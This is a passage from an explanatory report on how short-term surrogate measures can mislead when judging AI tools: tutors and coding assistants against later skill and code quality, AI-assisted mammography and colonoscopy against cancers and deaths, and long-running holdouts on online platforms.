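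*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* combined 21 studies of adolescents and young adults and also found that chatbots reduced distress, by 0.35 standard deviations (interval 0.24 to 0.46). Some studies with disappointing results appear to have gone unpublished, but correcting for this barely changed the estimate.

The Therabot and Rosie trials differed in more than length. Therabot's users began with clinically significant symptoms and most of Rosie's did not, so the Rosie trial doesn't show that such benefits fade within a year. But there is little evidence that the benefits last, either. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, which surveys earlier reviews, includes one that covered 32 trials up to May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. At least 22 of those trials lasted six weeks or less, and five lasted no more than a day.

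## Tutors and coding assistants: better work now, and ability or code quality later

Companies that sell AI tutors and coding assistants can count problems solved or tasks finished, but these counts are surrogates. A school wants students who can do maths, and a software company wants code that its programmers can go on changing for years. The counts seem more objective than users' mood or approval because an algebra answer is right or wrong and a program passes or fails its tests.

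### Three ways to practise maths

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al.) reports an experiment on nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. About fifty classes each took part in four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on their own, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem tested the same idea as one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

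Only the practice differed between classes. The researchers assigned each class to one of three arms. Control students had their textbook and notes. Students in the "GPT Base" arm also had a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. The "GPT Tutor" arm used the same model with much longer instructions, which included the correct solution, the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and a direction to give hints and never the full answer.

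| | Control | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score, with any AI help | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam score, without help | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

The scores for the two AI arms are the control average plus the estimated treatment effect. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on exam scores runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2, so very little of the 36-point gain in practice carried over.

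A company that judged its tutors by practice scores would have released either GPT Base or GPT Tutor as a clear improvement on the textbook. On the exam, neither tutor beat the textbook, and GPT Base came last. GPT Tutor scored higher than GPT Base on both measures, so ranking the two tutors by practice scores would have given the same order as the exam.

The size of the exam loss is less certain than its direction. The main estimate, a loss of 5.4 points, adjusts for earlier grades, teachers, graders and other factors. A simpler comparison, which the researchers had registered in advance, gave a loss of 3.5 points, or about 11% of the control score.

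### What the students believed

After each exam, the students rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. Those who had used GPT Base rated themselves no lower than the control students did, even though they had done worse. Those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better. Both groups were willing to give up more exam time in return for AI help than the control students were. A satisfaction survey would therefore have missed the harm, just as practice scores did.

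The students using GPT Base seem to have copied its answers. Their most common request was a version of "What is the answer?", and when the researchers asked GPT Base that question, it was right only 51% of the time. Its arithmetic errors and its wrong methods lowered practice scores by about the same amount, even though students know arithmetic fairly well and should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily. When GPT Base gave a wrong method during practice, this had no detectable effect on the matching exam problem, which suggests that students had not learned the method they were shown.

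It is unclear whether a more accurate model would do less harm. For problems that GPT-4 always got right, the estimated exam loss was still 3.5 points, but the uncertainty is large enough to include no loss. A model that never made mistakes would further raise practice scores, the surrogate, whether or not the students learned anything.

The exam took place in the same session as the practice, so the harm was not delayed. Practice scores were misleading from the start because they measured what the student and the chatbot could do together. A company could detect this in an afternoon by turning the chatbot off for the last half hour. But a same-day exam is itself a surrogate for what students know at the end of the year, and the experiment does not show whether the loss lasts.

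### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test on adults as part of an Anthropic fellowship programme. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Everyone could search the web, and a random half also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible, gave them at most 35 minutes, and then quizzed them without AI.

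The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, probably because programmers without AI ran into and had to fix more errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group.

The AI group was not significantly faster in the main study, though all 26 of its members finished both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 people without AI. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, partly because people without AI got stuck on details of Python unrelated to Trio. The researchers added hints about those details for the main study, and most of the AI group's speed advantage disappeared. The AI group scored lower on the quiz in both studies.

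Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
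| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people who learned most had asked the assistant to explain things, and most of them took only a few minutes longer than those who handed over the whole task. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to quiz scores. But people chose their own way of working, and the groups were tiny. The two who scored 86% may have been curious people who would have learned a lot anyway.

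Unlike the Turkish students, the programmers who used AI seem to have had some idea that they were learning less. Those without AI reported learning more, and some AI users said they had felt "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. Asking people what they learned may be a more useful check with experienced adults than with teenagers. The quiz came right after the tasks, so we do not know whether the AI users would catch up after a few weeks of real work with Trio.

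### Newer trials disagree

Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed the research on AI in education for Stanford University in November 2026. Of the 1,686 papers they collected, they counted only 52 that gave strong evidence of cause and effect. They conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when it produces their work, although neither use helps consistently.

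One of the newer trials contradicts the Turkish result. Contractor and Reyes asked 211 American undergraduates to learn an unfamiliar technical topic with either AI or traditional resources. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a supervised test taken without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. Students who had asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the AI write text lost their gains once they could no longer use it. The same paper cites trials with 1,222 participants in total in which AI lowered later unassisted performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

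Users in these comparisons, as in Shen and Tamkin's table, chose what to ask for, so the comparisons can't establish that explanations help and ready-made answers harm. Walker and colleagues describe a trial by Cao and colleagues that did randomise something close to this, with the opposite result. The researchers gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5, a newer model than those in the earlier experiments. Students who got the correct answer with an explanation straight away did better on a later test than students who first had to work through encouragement and hints. GPT Tutor's rule against giving answers may therefore matter less than the teachers' notes in its instructions. It may also matter whether students have tried the problem before they see the answer.

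Evidence from ordinary use suggests that copying harms learning. Rismanchian and colleagues studied a maths platform used in American schools and colleges before and after the release of ChatGPT. Students began to spend less time on text-based practice problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. In supervised tests, they also did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems. The students were not assigned to use ChatGPT, but a general decline in effort is an unlikely explanation because it would probably have affected both kinds of problem similarly.

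The bigger gap is the short follow-up. In the trials where gains lasted, the follow-up test came three days to a week later, and Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet that AI produces long-term gains. Longer trials are feasible, since Chung and colleagues followed 770 Taiwanese high-school students through a five-month programming course that ended with an unassisted exam. But all the students had the same AI tutor, so the trial shows only that adapting the order of the exercises to each student helped, by 0.15 standard deviations.

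Results from older models may still partly apply. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies, found no significant difference in learning between ChatGPT-3.5 and the more capable ChatGPT-4. But both models are now old, and the Stanford review stops at papers from June 2026, so it provides little evidence about the models students use today.

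### Code that someone has to change later

A coding assistant can also do harm unrelated to anyone's skill. If it writes code that works but is hard to follow, the harm comes months later when somebody has to change the code, and that person may not be the one who saved time by using the assistant.

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, looked for this cost in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent that can change many files at once. The projects had chosen Cursor for themselves, so the researchers matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted it. In outline, they then compared how much each group changed:

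effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

This removes fixed differences between the groups and any trend they share, such as open-source projects becoming less active. It still assumes that the adopters would have changed in the same way as the others without Cursor. That is plausible because the two groups had followed roughly parallel trends before adoption, but no test can prove it.

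In the first month, Cursor adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30% on average, and a score for how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%. Both stayed high. A one-month test that counted lines of code would have recorded the early gain but missed its disappearance and the lasting decline in code quality.

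He et al. find that greater code complexity reduces the amount of code added later, but they estimate that complexity would have to rise by roughly 300% to cancel the whole benefit of Cursor. A likelier explanation for the slowdown is that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and used it less. Projects did keep some of their extra speed in months when developers were still adjusting their Cursor settings.

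Much of the rise in warnings came from having more code. Once the researchers accounted for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though it still raised complexity by about 9%. The complexity score is also a surrogate for the time and effort a programmer will need to work with the code, and its designers had code written by people in mind.

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) measured that time directly in *Echoes of AI*. First, 76 programmers added a feature to a small recipe-finding web application, about half of them with an AI assistant. Then 75 other programmers each extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without AI.

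The second group took a median of 136 minutes to extend code written with AI and 173 minutes to extend code written without it. That difference could easily be chance, since the confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The quality of the finished code was nearly the same. This is good evidence against AI-assisted code greatly harming the next programmer, but it doesn't rule out a moderate slowdown, because 38 extra minutes would be a delay of about 22%. Two thirds of the people assigned to the second phase never submitted a valid solution, and anyone who gave up because the code was confusing is missing from these figures.

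Both studies may be right. Borg and colleagues tested one feature in a small application, whereas the Cursor projects accumulated code for months, often with few people to review it (the typical project had three contributors). The harm may also come from the amount of code AI adds. In the first phase of the recipe experiment, four people with AI each added more than 2,000 lines, while nobody without it added more than 660. A project could become harder to manage as it grows, even if each piece of code is as easy to change as before.

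Both studies also describe tools from 2024 and 2025, and newer agents may write simpler code or clean up the code they write. The more recent evidence is mostly opinion. In the survey in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do and had less control over its design. They reported practically no change in finding and fixing bugs.

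### Whether unassisted ability is the right outcome

The learning experiments all took the AI away before the test. One can object that students and programmers will always have AI at hand, so testing them without it measures the wrong thing, much as testing accountants on long division would. On this view, the practice score was the true outcome, and GPT Tutor more than doubled it.

Bastani and colleagues reply that ChatGPT takes over a much wider range of intellectual work than a calculator does, and that it is often wrong. The second point was strong when GPT-4 got half the problems wrong, but it has weakened as models have improved. Anthropic, in its summary of Shen and Tamkin's study, gives a related reason that depends less on everyday mistakes: people still need the skill to catch errors and oversee AI where the stakes are high. With this in mind, Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz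 to test debugging, reading code and understanding concepts. They left out writing code, partly because AI can easily correct syntax errors.

The answer probably depends on who is learning and why. A programmer who needs Trio only once can forget it afterwards without much harm. A fifteen-year-old needs this year's algebra to follow next year's lessons, and a student who can't do it may not know what to ask a chatbot for. So for school maths, the unassisted exam score seems much closer to the true outcome than the practice score.

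For adults at work the objection is harder to dismiss, and these experiments cannot settle it because they did not test whether people who had learned with AI were worse at using it later. A better experiment would randomly assign people to learn with or without AI, wait some months, and then give everyone AI for a harder task in which some of its answers are wrong. If both groups did equally well and caught as many errors, unassisted ability would matter much less than the quiz scores suggest. If those who had learned with AI missed more errors, the unassisted quiz would have been a useful early warning. The Turkish students' failure to catch arithmetic errors is weak evidence for the second result, but they were copying homework-style answers under time pressure, and a professional who is responsible for the outcome may check more carefully.

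Employers would also need to know how often AI fails in real work and whether a second AI catches those failures as reliably as a skilled person. The same questions apply to doctors, who may lose skills they already have when AI helps them look for cancer.

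## Cancer screening with AI: detection rates and what follows them

A hospital that uses AI to help its doctors screen for cancer can tell within months whether they are finding more cancers. But screening is meant to prevent deaths, which take many years to count, so researchers use several surrogates. In breast screening, the quickest to measure is the detection rate, the number of cancers that radiologists find per thousand women screened. The next measure is interval cancers, which surface after a clear mammogram (a breast X-ray) and before the next one is due. Researchers can then count advanced cancers, which have grown large or spread, and finally deaths.

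Finding more cancers at screening doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. Suppose AI finds a small tumour in a woman's breast that radiologists would have missed. The detection rate rises by the same amount whether or not the tumour would ever have harmed her. Without AI, it might have become a lump within a year and eventually killed her, in which case early treatment may save her. It might also have grown so slowly that she would have died of something else without ever noticing it. Doctors call detecting such a cancer overdiagnosis. The woman has surgery and perhaps radiotherapy without benefit, and nobody can tell afterwards that she didn't need them.

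The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, is a partial check for overdiagnosis. If AI finds tumours that would soon have caused symptoms, the rate should fall. Finding more overdiagnosed tumours doesn't change the rate, because they would never have caused symptoms. But the rate also stays the same if AI finds tumours that radiologists would have caught at the next screening, so an unchanged rate doesn't prove overdiagnosis.

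### The Swedish mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

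The trial's investigators reported detection rates first. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per thousand with AI and 5.1 without, just short of a significant difference. A later analysis found rates of 6.4 and 5.0, with no significant rise in false alarms and 44% less reading for radiologists. A health service could have adopted the software on those results, but the investigators had chosen interval cancers as the trial's primary outcome and waited another two years to count them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

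| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (mostly over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |
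| Interval cancers outside the least aggressive subtype | 43 | 59 |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish a reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reports that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%.

The investigators designed MASAI as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one. They decided in advance that AI would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than the control group's. It passed narrowly, as the data ruled out an increase of more than 18%. This is the right test for a health service that is short of radiologists and wants to save their time without missing more cancers, but a service that hopes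 to save more lives would want evidence that interval cancers fall.

The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks. The formula is:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, sensitivity was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If AI had found the same number of extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would have been 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers, and overdiagnosed cancers count towards it as much as dangerous ones.

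At these rates, radiologists with AI found about 75 more cancers at screening, and about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening, appeared after the trial's follow-up, or never appeared. Some evidence suggests that they were not mainly harmless. AI improved sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more likely to stay harmless. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, notes that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and interprets this as a sign of genuine benefit. That is plausible, but a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused harm can also be small, invasive and confined to the breast.

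Longer follow-up could show whether the extra cancers were found early or overdiagnosed. If AI only found cancers sooner, the control group's total should catch up over later screenings, whereas overdiagnosis would leave a lasting gap. This comparison works only while the control group is screened without AI. Once both groups are screened with it, radiologists will find the harmless cancers in both, and the gap may close even if overdiagnosis was common.

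Better reading can prevent only some interval cancers. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists review the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later had interval cancers. The radiologists saw possible signs of cancer in 31% and nothing abnormal in the rest. If Sweden is similar, catching every visible sign would reduce interval cancers by about a third, so a true reduction of 12% would be a respectable result. But the MASAI trial would have needed more than five times as many women for a 12% reduction to reach statistical significance.

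Newer software may not prevent more interval cancers even if it flags more of the cancers that radiologists already find. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the figure was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

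MASAI has not shown whether AI reduces deaths, or even advanced cancers. There were fewer large and aggressive interval cancers with AI, but the counts are small and Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish trial, which measures an outcome closer to death from breast cancer. Its investigators use AI to select women with clear mammograms but high risk scores, and offer a random half of them an MRI scan. The primary outcome, measured over 27 months, combines interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 mm, and cancers that have reached the lymph nodes.

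### Adenomas and later bowel cancer

A colonoscopy can prevent cancer as well as find it. The doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that are benign but can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Detection and Differentiation of Colon Polyps* reports that this rate ranges from 7% to 53% among doctors.

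This rate is a surrogate for preventing bowel cancer, and it works well for comparing doctors, because patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop cancer afterwards. *Current Status and Future Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* cites a study in which each additional percentage point was associated with 3% fewer cancers after colonoscopy and 5% fewer fatal ones.

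Doctors miss about a quarter of adenomas, according to *Benefits and challenges in implementation of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a statement by the World Endoscopy Organization. Some never come into the camera's view, and others appear on the screen but the doctor doesn't recognise them. Detection software marks possible polyps (growths of any kind) on the live video, so it can help only with adenomas that come into view.

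*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, by Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, summarizes 44 randomised trials of CADe with more than 30,000 patients.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 44.7% | 36.7% |
| Examinations that found an advanced precancerous growth | 12.7% | 11.5% |
| Examinations that found a polyp with no potential for cancer | 34.0% | 28.8% |
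| Adenomas per examination | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The software raises the detection rate, but most of the additional adenomas are small. Examinations with AI found 0.22 more adenomas on average, of which about 0.01, or one in twenty, were advanced, meaning large or otherwise closer to becoming cancer. Nearly one in five of the adenomas found without AI was advanced. The small gain in advanced adenomas could be due to chance. Doctors using the software also removed more polyps that could never have become cancer. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, a common harmless type.

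### Why a good measure of doctors may be a poor measure of software

The link between detection rates and later cancers comes from comparing doctors, so it may not hold for software. If it did, an increase of eight percentage points would prevent about 22% of the cancers that appear after colonoscopy (0.97⁸ ≈ 0.78). Doctors with high rates probably examine the bowel more carefully, taking their time and looking behind folds, which also helps them find large, flat and hidden growths. This care may be what protects their patients, and the extra adenomas they find are partly a sign of it. Software raises the rate by pointing out small adenomas already on the screen, but it does not bring hidden growths into view.

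*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in the journal *Endoscopy*, warns that AI may "decouple" the detection rate from later cancer and allow doctors to game the rate. In this form of Goodhart's law, a careless doctor could reach the target detection rate by switching on the software, and the hospital would lose its warning that the doctor is careless.

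*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that linked an increase in the adenoma detection rate to a lower risk of cancer and death. This is more relevant than a comparison of different doctors, but doctors who improve without software have probably become more careful, so the link may not hold for increases produced by AI. To establish trial-level surrogacy for AI, researchers would need trials that measured its effects on both adenomas and later cancers, and none of the 44 trials measured the effect on later cancers.

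The letter also suggests that AI could make doctors miss dangerous growths by distracting them with trivial ones. It reanalyses a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers per examination without AI as with it, and more large adenomas too. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the study was not randomised, and doctors may have examined higher-risk patients without the software. The randomised trials are better evidence. In them, doctors found slightly more advanced growths with AI, which suggests that the software does not generally distract doctors from them.

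### Three panels, one body of evidence

In March 2025, three expert panels published advice on the software. All three relied on the same review of trials and the same computer model, which simulated 100,000 people in their sixties for ten years after a colonoscopy.

| Per 10,000 people over ten years | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
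| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People who need follow-up colonoscopies | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |

On these estimates, about 58 more people need follow-up for every cancer prevented. The burden is much more certain than the benefit, because guidelines recommend re-examining people who have had adenomas removed. The modellers estimated the benefit from the observed link between doctors' detection rates and their patients' later cancers. Because this estimate assumes that detection rates remain a valid surrogate when software raises them, it cannot be evidence that they do.

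In a 2025 *BMJ* guideline, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues advised against routine use of computer-aided detection. They thought the benefits were too small and uncertain to justify more colonoscopies, anxiety and overdiagnosis. Bretthauer and colleagues, for the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, voted 13 to 6 in favour because they thought most well-informed patients would accept the extra follow-up for a chance of avoiding cancer. Both panels called their recommendations weak. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation either way. Its *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* calls the detection rate an "important surrogate outcome" but describes the evidence on cancer and deaths as very uncertain.

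The panels disagreed mainly about how to weigh a possible benefit against a likely burden. They also considered slightly different patients, as the European advice covers only screening and follow-up of earlier polyps, while the *BMJ* advice includes people with symptoms.

A longer time horizon could make the software look much better. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* cites another model, which simulates Americans from age 45 until they die or reach 100 and predicts 79 fewer cancers and 34 fewer deaths per 10,000 people. Adenomas can take many years to become cancer, so a ten-year model may miss much of the benefit of removing them. But a lifetime model relies on assumptions for longer, and the software is too new for anyone to have checked them. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* points to ACCEPT, a large ongoing study, for evidence on whether better detection leads to fewer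 cancers and deaths.

### Polish doctors with the software switched off

A detection rate measured with AI also doesn't measure how well doctors work without it. Doctors might come to depend on the software, like the students and programmers who did worse once they lost their assistants. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, investigated this at four Polish clinics that took part in ACCEPT. From late 2021, the clinics' software turned on or off depending on the date. The researchers could therefore compare the colonoscopies that the same 19 doctors performed without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

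| Period | Software | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics had AI | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After they introduced it | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After they introduced it | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four clinics, and the drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when working without it. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less around the screen when they had AI help.

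But the patients changed too. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the clinics could take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen with or without the software, as it did. The researchers adjusted for what they knew about the patients, but the reason for the examination was missing for 37% of them. Doctors may also have hurried because they had nearly twice as many patients, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took.

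The fall is also less alarming if the missed adenomas were mostly tiny. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per unaided examination before AI was introduced and 0.063 afterwards. Too few were found to rule out a loss, but there is no sign of one.

If the doctors did lose skill, trials of the software may have exaggerated its benefits. A trial that covered only the second period would have credited AI with raising detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, even though the doctors had achieved 28.4% before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the benefit in randomised trials. An A/B test of a coding assistant could exaggerate the benefits in the same way if it compared each programmer's days with and without the tool, because any loss of skill would make the tool look more useful. Researchers can check for this by recording how people performed before the test began.

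The researchers first told a reporter that the result "points to a genuine change in behavior", according to The Hospitalist. By December 2025, in a reply to letters about the study, they described the result as hypothesis-generating, which fits the evidence better, and called for trials to determine whether the effect was real.

Some critics accepted the drop but disputed what it meant. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argued that when software does a task reliably, doctors may practise it less and turn their attention to other tasks, such as making sure the whole bowel wall comes into view. They called this "skill reallocation" and considered it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails or misleads them. This is possible, but the Polish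 data don't show whether the doctors improved at anything else. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried about sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancer. The software helps less with these, and the Polish detection rate did not include them.

### The Norwegian follow-up

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which excludes the tiny growths that account for much of AI's apparent benefit.

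| Examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but made no significant difference to the experienced ones. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before, but the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a meaningful loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their examinations in the last phase came on average about two years after their first in the study, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some harm from AI.

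The two studies could both be right, because they tested different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors get used to working without AI again. That would be reassuring for a clinic that gives up the software, but not for one where it occasionally breaks down, because the doctors there would have to work without it before they had readjusted.

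Other evidence also makes a large, lasting loss seem less likely. In the Japanese study, unaided detection rates held up over three years, though doctors' growing experience could again have offset a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

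Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in random order. Hospitals can start more simply by tracking detection with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the software off, as Van de Sande and colleagues advise. A hospital that uses AI for every patient has no unaided detection rate to track, so it may not discover that its doctors have lost a skill until they have to work without AI.

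## Long-running holdouts on search, advertising and social platforms

A company that gives every user a new feature has nobody left to compare them with, and a hospital that uses AI for every patient has the same problem. Large online platforms avoid this by keeping a holdout, a small group of randomly chosen users who go without a change for months or years after everyone else gets it.

Companies usually decide whether to release a change long before then. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. The tests that inform a launch at those platforms typically run for one to two weeks. A holdout can show whether the effects seen in those weeks last, grow, fade or change direction.

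### What different holdouts estimate

| Design | What the groups get | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|---|
| One feature held back | Everyone has the feature except the holdout | The long-run effect of that feature |
| A team's changes held back | The holdout misses everything the team releases, typically for 6 to 12 months | The combined effect of all those changes |
| A feature later withdrawn | One group has the feature for a while and then loses it, and the other never has it | How having had the feature changed people |

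The combined effect of a team's changes is often smaller than the sum of the effects measured in its A/B tests. Two features may compete for the same user time, and companies release the features that tested best, which usually include some whose results were inflated by chance. A team-wide holdout measures the combined effect but can't separate the effects of individual changes, so the benefits of several good changes can mask the harm from a bad one.

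Withdrawing a feature shows whether it changed people's habits. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) describes an experiment in which Spotify recommended podcasts to some listeners based on their tastes. The effects were large during the experiment but shrank quickly after it ended, and some disappeared.

### How Google measured ad blindness

Google earns money when people click on the ads beside its search results. If it shows more ads, people click on more of them that day. But if the ads are poor, people may gradually learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. Good ads can lead people to pay more attention to ads over time.

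Running an A/B test for longer did not reveal this learning. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains that the learned effect is often much smaller than the immediate one, and that the immediate effect changes with the season and with other updates to the search engine. If an ad change brings in fewer extra clicks in its third month than in its first, people may have learned to ignore the ads, or the drop may be seasonal.

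Their first solution was to show one group the new ads for several months, then show both groups the same ads again and compare how often they clicked. Any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned. The drawback was that they had no results until the treatment ended.

The researchers therefore added another group. Google tracked users by cookies, small files that a website stores in the browser. Every day, the researchers drew a fresh random set of cookies from a large pool whose users saw the usual ads, and showed the users in that set the new ads for that day only.

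| Group | Ads in earlier months | Ads today |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Usual | Usual |
| One-day group | Usual | New |
| Long-term group | New | New |

The two effects can then be calculated separately on any day:

immediate effect = clicks in one-day group − clicks in control group

learned effect = clicks in long-term group − clicks in one-day group

Suppose that, per thousand searches, the control group clicks on 100 ads, the one-day group on 110 and the long-term group on 106. The new ads add 10 clicks at first, but 4 of those are lost as people learn to ignore some of the ads. A short A/B test would measure a gain of 10, although the lasting gain is 6.

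In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. Each time, people's willingness to click moved quickly at first and then more slowly towards a new level. They report that the direction depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on, meaning how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they linked to were.

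Google used these results to change its products. In 2011 it changed its ad-ranking formula to give more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. They consider the idea that "more ads equals more money" wrong in the long run, though they accept that short A/B tests might support it.

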